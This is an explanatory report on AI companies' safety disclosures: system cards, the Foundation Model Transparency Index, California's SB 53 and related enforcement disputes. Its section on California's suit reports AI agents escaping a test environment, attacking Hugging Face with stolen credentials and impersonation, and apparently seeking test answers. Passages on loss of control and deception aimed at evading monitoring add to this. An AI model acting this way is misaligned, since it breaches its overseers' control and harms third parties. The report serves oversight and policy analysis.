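OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and did not plan to publish a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The 2023 White House promise gives this explanation some support, since it covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and GPT-4.1 beat OpenAI's existing models on only some tests, mostly of programming. But OpenAI decided for itself which models counted as frontier, and without a card, outsiders had less evidence to dispute its decision.

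Meta published a safety report for Llama 4, which critics found short and lacking in detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the missing detail. For Llama 2, Meta had listed the kinds of harmful request it considered, from terrorism to unqualified medical advice, but it published no such list for Llama 4.

### Google's Deep Think update

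The February 2026 update to Google's Deep Think raised the question of when a changed product needs a new report. Google released the update to Ultra subscribers and, through an early-access programme, to developers. Its first defence was that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied.

Even if Google was right about the underlying model, that would not settle the matter, because the clause Gallagher quotes from Google's framework depends on what the updated product can do, whichever model it runs on.

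Besides its jump on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the updated Deep Think scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, against 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. These gaps probably overstate the effect of the update, because the baseline is the ordinary model rather than the earlier Deep Think. Skill at puzzles is weak evidence of danger. However, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports gold-medal-level results on the written part of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, and chemical weapons are among the risks Google's framework covers.

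Google could easily have published a separate card for the update, as it had for the previous generation of Deep Think, or added evaluations to an existing card, since its cards carry a notice that it may do so as it improves a model, but it did neither. If Deep Think already ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the public had no report for about a week, until Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) appeared. The harm was probably slight, since only some customers had access.

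Some later gaps are in what the cards contain. OpenAI's 2026 cards, for example, omit risk ratings, which matters mostly because of California's law. Officials have sometimes gained access to models before the public. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. Such early access may make a model safer, but it informs the public only if someone publishes the results.

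### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Individual cases attract attention because they are bad, so they are a poor guide to how companies usually behave. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model's abilities, risks, safeguards and other properties, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

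Two researchers score each indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 judgements, compared with 76% agreement in the scoring of the White House commitments. Each indicator comes with notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer, which probably helps them agree.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
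| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers' own search | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Reports from all 14 companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 40.7 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged |

Much of the rise in 2024 happened because the researchers asked companies to write reports for the index. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 indicators.

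About two thirds of the fall in the average score in 2025, often given as 58 to 40, comes from the change in which companies were scored, rather than from companies becoming less open. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, based on the scores that Wan and colleagues report, a drop of about six points. Four companies were new in 2025. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, which lowered the average by about eight points. The other three points come from the departure of companies that had scored better in 2024 than those that stayed.

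Even the six-point drop is not a clean measure, because the researchers made the scoring stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in broad terms, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A few changes made points easier to earn. For instance, a company that lacks the information can now earn a point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

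Anthropic and Mistral also stopped sending reports, so the researchers compiled reports for them. Reports that companies prepare score about twice as high as those the researchers compile. Companies can add unpublished information to their own reports, and those that decline to take part may be less open anyway.

Disclosure by the big developers probably did get worse in 2025, but by much less than 17 points. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Companies could still improve their scores under the new criteria, as IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. The share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report also fell, from 74% to 30%,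 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### What companies report and what they leave out

The index's average covers energy use and organisation charts as well as safety, so individual indicators are more useful for judging system cards. The table shows how many companies earned each point in 2025.

| What the company discloses | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
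| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| How it protects the model's weights from theft | 8 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| The outside parties it hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
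| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Nearly every company publishes its capability scores, but few publish enough for an outsider to check them. The last row matters because a model that has seen the test questions in training may get a high score from memory.

The four companies that reported risk tests at release were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. That is 31%, the same share as in the White House study, where five of 16 companies reported safety evaluations. Google may have missed this point because it was late with Gemini 2.5, and the results must appear when the model does. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate review of 100 model cards. More than 90% covered technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in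 fewer than half.

Wan and colleagues give commercial reasons for the imbalance, and add that published risk results could help customers who later sue. Buyers also affect how much companies disclose. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, whose models are much more likely to have dangerous capabilities, scored between 31 and 46. IBM scored 95, but for a small model that cost about $10 million to build.

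Direct requests seem to help. When the researchers sent companies their provisional scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added information on 19 indicators on average, and their scores rose by nearly ten points. Some of that gain came only from correcting things the researchers had missed. Still, the method resembles the *BMJ Open* trial, in which a student compared each paper with the checklist and wrote back about the gaps. The index also prompted companies to disclose how they protect model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing about this.

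### STREAM

A company can publish the result of a risk test without giving readers enough information to interpret it. Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 40% on a set of virology questions. If the safeguards were on, the model may have refused half the questions and answered 80% of the rest correctly. Someone who bypassed the safeguards could then get a score near 80%. Unless the card also includes a human score, readers can't tell whether 40% is below a student's level or above an expert's.

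McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting such tests, starting with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological dangers. They cite CONSORT as a precedent. Like its developers, they consulted widely, speaking to 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 questions in six groups, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test.

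| Group | Examples of what a report should give |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test bears on, and what result would signal or rule out concern |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions, how the testers marked the answers, and how far markers agreed |
| Test conditions | Exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how the testers drew out its abilities |
| The model's results | Average or best score, margin of uncertainty, and number of runs |
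| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why a human comparison was not feasible |
| Interpretation | Overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, disagreements, and time allowed for review before release |

Some of this information is easy to add while writing the card. A team can look up the model version long after the test, just as a laboratory can look up how it fed its animals. (Academic papers often omit even such basics. Gringras and Salahshoor found the date of testing in only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full.) But if a team didn't decide before the test what result would count as dangerous, it can't fix that when writing the card. The items on interpretation therefore serve part of the purpose of a trial registry, particularly the item on whether the company recorded its criteria in advance.

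Companies can fairly object that some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving these out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. This deals with most of the secrecy problem, provided the body has the time and skill to check the details.

STREAM includes a three-page template for companies and a rubric that outsiders can use to grade cards. The example report that McCaslin and colleagues grade is stylised, so it gives no baseline like the 44% for papers on prediction models. The standard also doesn't oblige companies to use it. New checklists in medicine usually raised scores by a few points at most in their early years, and STREAM would probably do the same unless someone checks the cards and asks for what is missing.

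Like CONSORT, STREAM grades only the reporting, so a high score would not show that a test was good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) introduces a tool for scoring how completely developers report tests of language models. It warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as if it were evidence of a rigorous test.

### The fullest cards

The best cards contain far more than the companies promised. *AI Transparency Atlas*, which compared documents from five companies, describes the safety evaluations in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as the most extensive. Several outside organisations tried to make the model misbehave, and OpenAI also reported tests for biological and cybersecurity risks, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

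Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole. It covered reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and studies of the model's internal workings. It also assessed the model's welfare, which concerns whether the model might have interests that deserve moral consideration, though none of the White House, G7 or Seoul promises calls for a welfare assessment.

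Google's reporting has improved since Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more essential information than earlier cards, including on training data. The company also published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The framework covers four kinds of severe risk (weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and harmful manipulation) and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The report came out three months before the Deep Think update, so Google evidently had the means to report on a new model in detail.

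Companies with the fullest safety sections can be very secretive about other topics. In the 2025 index, Anthropic earned 80% of the points on safeguards and none on computing power. For 27 of the 100 indicators, it replied that the information was proprietary. DeepSeek earned 44% on computing power and 20% on risks. A single average hides these differences, so people worried about biological weapons would learn much more from Anthropic's reports than its score of 46 suggests.

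Companies can also report on models they have not released, which a card published at launch would not cover. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased model, known as Model 2, and new alignment concerns in a risk report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Employees may use such a model for months before the public sees it, and it could do harm during that time if it acts against its developer's intentions.

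## California's SB 53 and other laws that make the promises binding

The arguments over late and missing system cards in 2025 were about voluntary promises. Since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have also had legal duties in California under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The legislators built on what companies were already doing. In the preamble, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they credit the major developers with making safety frameworks standard practice, but find that not all of them report consistently or fully enough.

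### What developers must do

The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many. The duty to have a safety framework applies only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

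SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. The law sets no thresholds and specifies no safeguards, so a company can choose almost any rules, provided it follows them.

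The frameworks need to cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover bias or the protection of children, which were part of the White House commitments.

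| What the developer must do | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026, with a review at least once a year | Everyone |
| Publish any material change to it, with reasons | Within 30 days | Everyone |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | Everyone |
| Summarise its assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
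| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

A developer can publish the report on each new model as part of a system card. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments the company made under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also sets a deadline, which is an improvement on the voluntary promises, which had none. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model and would probably have missed that deadline.

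The law does less to settle disputes about updates. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each company describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Google updated Deep Think in February 2026 without a new model card, six weeks after the law took effect, and whether the update required a new report still depended partly on Google's own criteria.

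The law also leaves a gap by giving companies 30 days to publish a changed framework. Read literally, it would let a company weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker rule the next day and tell the public a month later. Anthropic's policy is stricter than the law because it requires each new version to be published by the day it takes effect. The law still requires companies to justify the change publicly, much as CONSORT asks trialists to declare a change of outcome.

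Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers therefore know that the company withheld something, which they usually can't tell from an ordinary system card.

Few events count as critical safety incidents under SB 53. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its weights. The only category that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

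SB 53 was tougher before it was amended. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Anthropic supported the bill. The public will learn about incidents mainly from an anonymised annual report, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027.

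### Who can enforce it

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the penalty. Anyone may report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but a watchdog that thinks a company has broken its framework can only ask the attorney general to act.

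A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether releasing a model without a promised safeguard incurs one penalty or many. The size of the penalty may matter less than whether companies expect to pay it. The FDA can impose much larger fines for missing trial results, but it has fined none of the sponsors it formally notified.

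The attorney general also needs evidence from inside the company, which the whistleblower rules help provide. A developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on what the company has done. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

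SB 53's whistleblower rules probably affect conduct more directly than any other part of the law, since staff are among the few people who know whether a company followed its framework. But the rules don't cover an engineer on another team who comes across a problem by chance. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The checking is much less developed. SB 53 does not require an outside audit of whether a company follows its framework, and it does not assign any state body to test models. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to become better able to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information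 about serious incidents. They regard the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later ones.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies, which may help with the checking that California lacks. Illinois also has a similar framework, and Ziosi and colleagues trace both to SB 53.

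Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model the framework covers. EU regulators can therefore compare the reports to the framework without relying on what a company chooses to make public.

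Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order changes. These powers are four months old, so there is no enforcement record yet from which to judge how often the Commission will use them.

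### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken the law and its own main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company argued that the framework's "ambiguous" wording was meant to cover only models that also had long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in proxy tests, and OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model lacked it.

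The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because its previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode helped sponsor SB 53 and wants companies to take it seriously, but commentators with no such role had also found the wording clear.

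OpenAI's case is weakest on timing. It published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model and left the framework unchanged. The law would have let it add the phrase about autonomy to the framework with a short justification. The Midas Project similarly argued that any unclear rule needed clarifying before the release.

Confusion over the wording might not excuse OpenAI either. SB 53 exempts misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court deciding which reading was right might give some weight to what the framework's writers say they meant. If it rejected OpenAI's reading, good faith might reduce the penalty without removing the violation.

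The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No case over the model appears to have followed.

### Documents written for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI says the document is its framework under the Californian law and also the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The company still uses the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

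Anthropic had already made the same split. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary document.

Critics object that such a law gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own rules. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, requiring only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it, and change it when necessary.

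OpenAI's two frameworks give the objection some support. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because the Preparedness Framework linked a particular rating to particular safeguards. In the new document's section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures for a model's capability, without linking specific safeguards to levels of risk. A watchdog would find it harder to show that the company had broken that promise.

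In other ways, the new document promises more. It covers loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and describes three levels of that risk. It also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures reduce that risk enough. This resembles part of the Seoul promise to stop, though breaking it could now bring a penalty. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using what it calls a "holistic judgment".

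The split may also protect companies less than it seems to. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which also describes the Preparedness Framework. The law's ban on misleading statements applies to statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it had followed its voluntary framework, the attorney general could still have a case.

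A modest promise that a state can enforce may be worth more than an ambitious one that a company can drop at will. That depends on the law not leading companies to weaken their voluntary documents, and nobody can observe what those documents would have contained without it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mostly because of competitors, so the law probably had little to do with that change.

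### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's new framework also soon led to an accusation. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers for most of them. In the second tier for loss of control, for example, a model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. In the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

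OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that none of their system cards gave a risk tier. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It told Forlini and Nolan that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. The cards did include evaluations under the older framework, which rated Astra "Critical," the highest level, for cybersecurity.

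Part of the accusation is about labels. A "Critical" rating means a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously, which is close to how OpenAI describes its third cyber tier, so readers can make a good guess at the missing tier. OpenAI had no tier to report for harmful manipulation, because it calls its approach exploratory and has not yet defined any levels.

Loss of control is more serious, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it. The older framework does cover AI that improves itself, one part of the category. SB 53 requires a company to summarize the assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the new framework, the results belonged in the card, and if it did not, it needs to explain why the framework did not require it to.

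The wording gives OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and says the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory" apart from those on self-improvement. But in the same document it says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, and reviews the tiers for each kind of risk before accepting the remaining risk, so it would struggle to argue that it had nothing to summarise. A court might accept a discussion elsewhere in the card as a sufficient summary, since SB 53 does not mention tiers.

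OpenAI could probably have avoided the argument by adding a few sentences to each card. Even if it had said only that it had not assigned a tier, and why, readers would have learned more than they did from its silence.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment, attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and accessed five customer datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

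The next month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may well have been sincere. A stricter law would also bind competitors, which would address the complaint that a careful company loses ground by acting alone. Three weeks later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the existing law.

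California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco.

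California Attorney General Bonta makes allegations in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that no court has yet tested. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. He says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that by its own account it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI.

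According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that the state counts only 27 incidents that the company had made public. If both figures are right, OpenAI disclosed about a third of the incidents at most. They could range from a trivial breach of a test's rules to an attack on another organisation, so the share is weak evidence of how serious the undisclosed ones were.

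SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents, even in confidence, unless they caused serious harm or involved the specific kind of deception the law covers. The 15-day reporting deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, and a company that monitors its agents badly will discover and report fewer of them.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstruction, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had not commented when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) was published. In an August report on the attack, the company acknowledged that its models had got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said that the incident had not affected customer data or its services, and that it was building more isolated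 test environments and adding monitoring. If OpenAI did withhold what investigators asked for, that is hard to reconcile with its request for a stronger transparency law.

The suit relies on two California laws that are older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists the main claims, which include misleading statements about safety, agents' use of impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials, and the development of powerful models without safeguards to match the risk.

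The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus the return of any profits from the alleged practices. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Courts can also count violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger.

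Neither the statutes cited on the front of the complaint nor the penalties that Xinhua describes come from SB 53. California has apparently not yet sought an SB 53 penalty from any company. Bonta has good legal reasons to use other laws here. SB 53 provides only for penalties, and he wants court orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests its models. The attack also caused far less harm than the deaths or billion-dollar losses in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

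Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalises this kind of failure when the policy is a company's published framework. OpenAI's framework mainly covers models it has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. To fine OpenAI for breaking the framework, the state would therefore have to show that it covered these experimental models.

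## How far the medical record applies to AI companies

The medical record is a good guide to AI companies only if the two are alike in whatever decided the outcome in medicine. There, authors met far more of a standard when somebody checked their paper against it and could hold the paper back. The table shows who could do both in each of the eight cases, and other conditions that plausibly affect whether people keep a promise.

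| Case | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What a breach costs | How visible a breach is | Can the promiser change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | Trialists, statisticians and editors | Reviewers and editors, seldom | Usually nothing | Visible to anyone who scores the paper | No |
| TRIPOD and AI checklists | Researchers in the field | Almost nobody | Usually nothing | Visible to anyone who scores the paper | No |
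| Journals' tests of ways to check authors | Guideline developers; the journal picks the items | Nobody, a reviewer or a trained checker | From nothing to a delayed paper | Obvious to a trained checker | No |
| Trial registration and results | Journal editors and lawmakers | Editors, regulators and public trackers | Rejection by a journal; US fines that exist mainly on paper | High for a missing entry or result | No |
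| White House commitments | Companies and the White House | Outside researchers | Bad publicity | Low, since most promises concern unpublished work | A company can stop mentioning them |
| Seoul safety frameworks | Each company | The company, then watchdogs | Bad publicity | Low, unless the limit is a number on a public test | Yes |
| System cards | Each company | Journalists and academic scorers | Bad publicity | High for a missing card, low for a missing test | Yes |
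| SB 53 and similar laws | Lawmakers set duties; each company writes its framework | Attorney general or regulator | Up to $1 million per violation in California | Low without a whistleblower | Yes, for the framework, with published reasons |

The medical and AI cases are similar in who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. An author who ignored TRIPOD in 2018 risked little beyond some criticism, and the same is true of a company that leaves a risk test out of a system card today. The cases differ most in the last column, because a company can edit its own safety framework to suit a model, which no author can do with TRIPOD to suit a paper.

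### Reasons to expect AI companies to do better

Only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, and they employ people to write and apply them. Many of the obstacles that medical authors describe, such as not knowing which guideline to use, hardly apply to a company that wrote the rule itself. Resources seem to help. Under Europe's rule on trial results, companies reported a far larger share of their trials than universities and hospitals did. Wang and colleagues found that the White House signatories with the highest scores were mostly members of the Frontier Model Forum, which includes some of the richest companies in the world.

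But companies with the resources to comply don't always do so. When the journals' registration rule took effect, Pfizer named a primary outcome for nearly all its newly registered trials, while Novartis, which also had enough staff to comply, named one for almost none.

The small number of companies probably matters more for the people checking them. Suppose the dozen companies release 60 models a year in total, and comparing each system card with its company's framework takes seven hours, the longest the COMPare team needed for one trial. The checking would then take 420 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. Checking the world's medical papers would take far more work. However, a reader of system cards can check only what companies put in them.

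AI companies also attract far more press coverage than a typical clinical trial does. Reporters were asking Google about the missing Gemini 2.5 card within days of the launch, but Google still took weeks to publish one, and OpenAI defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a card. Publicity has had mixed results in medicine too. European universities began posting their overdue results after campaigners ranked them by name, while *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed none of the COMPare team's letters. Publicity seems to work best when a named organisation has an obvious gap that it can fill quickly. A missing document fits that description much better than a skipped safeguard. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, so no reporter could have been expected to notice sooner.

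Companies are probably more likely to keep safety commitments they wrote themselves, partly because they can write ones that require very little. But writing a commitment does not ensure that a company will keep it. In medicine, trial teams choose the outcomes in their own protocols and have every reason to understand them, yet most of the trials that the COMPare team checked did not report those outcomes correctly. The AI record is no more encouraging. xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty, and when critics said OpenAI had broken its own framework, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous.

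### Reasons to expect them to do worse

Researchers compete for space in journals, but filling in a checklist takes them only hours and cannot lose them the lead in a market. An AI company that holds back a finished model might lose its lead. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause, which is good evidence that rivalry weakens promises about conduct.

Rivalry's effect on disclosure is less clear, since a fuller system card does not delay a model by months. Rivalry can also raise standards. The three companies that scored highest on the Foundation Model Transparency Index sell mainly to business customers, who want to know what they are buying. Williams and Freund point to a clause in Anthropic's new policy that promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. The condition on cost makes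 this a much weaker promise than a pause, but it still pushes the company toward stronger safeguards.

AI companies have a better excuse for secrecy than most researchers do, at least on security. But drug companies have secrets too, and pressure can still get them to disclose more. Most of Merck's registry entries gave no useful name for the drug, but the company corrected nearly all of them around the time of the journals' deadline. Presumably the names had never been very sensitive. Many of the details missing from AI companies' reports also have little to do with secrecy, such as whether a company has a bug bounty or whether its safeguards were switched on during a test.

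The most serious objection to comparing AI companies with medicine is that the best results in medicine all came where somebody had the power to refuse publication or approval. The orthodontic journal held back trial reports until they were complete, the registration rule worked because authors wanted to publish, and sponsors seeking approval for a drug posted results for every trial the US law covered. An AI company, by contrast, publishes its system card on its own website and releases its model when it likes.

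Most of the medical evidence, though, comes from journals that did little to enforce reporting standards. The prediction model papers that met 39% to 44% of TRIPOD appeared in journals that seldom checked compliance, and most of the leading journals surveyed in 2014 did not require authors to use CONSORT. Researchers publishing there worked in conditions much like the ones AI companies face now. Because AI companies have no gatekeeper, medicine's best results can't serve as a guide, but its ordinary results are still fairly relevant.

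AI companies can rewrite their own safety commitments, a freedom with no good counterpart in medicine. CONSORT has had four versions in thirty years. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years, and the introduction calls the policy voluntary and "a living document". OpenAI also revises its rules, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents that year's revision as setting stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the new text no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy with the update overall.

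OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had just concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. A serious incident is a good reason to revise a safety policy, and the new rules may be stricter, but OpenAI was changing them just as a model was about to test them. A trial team that changed its outcomes at the equivalent point would have to declare the change.

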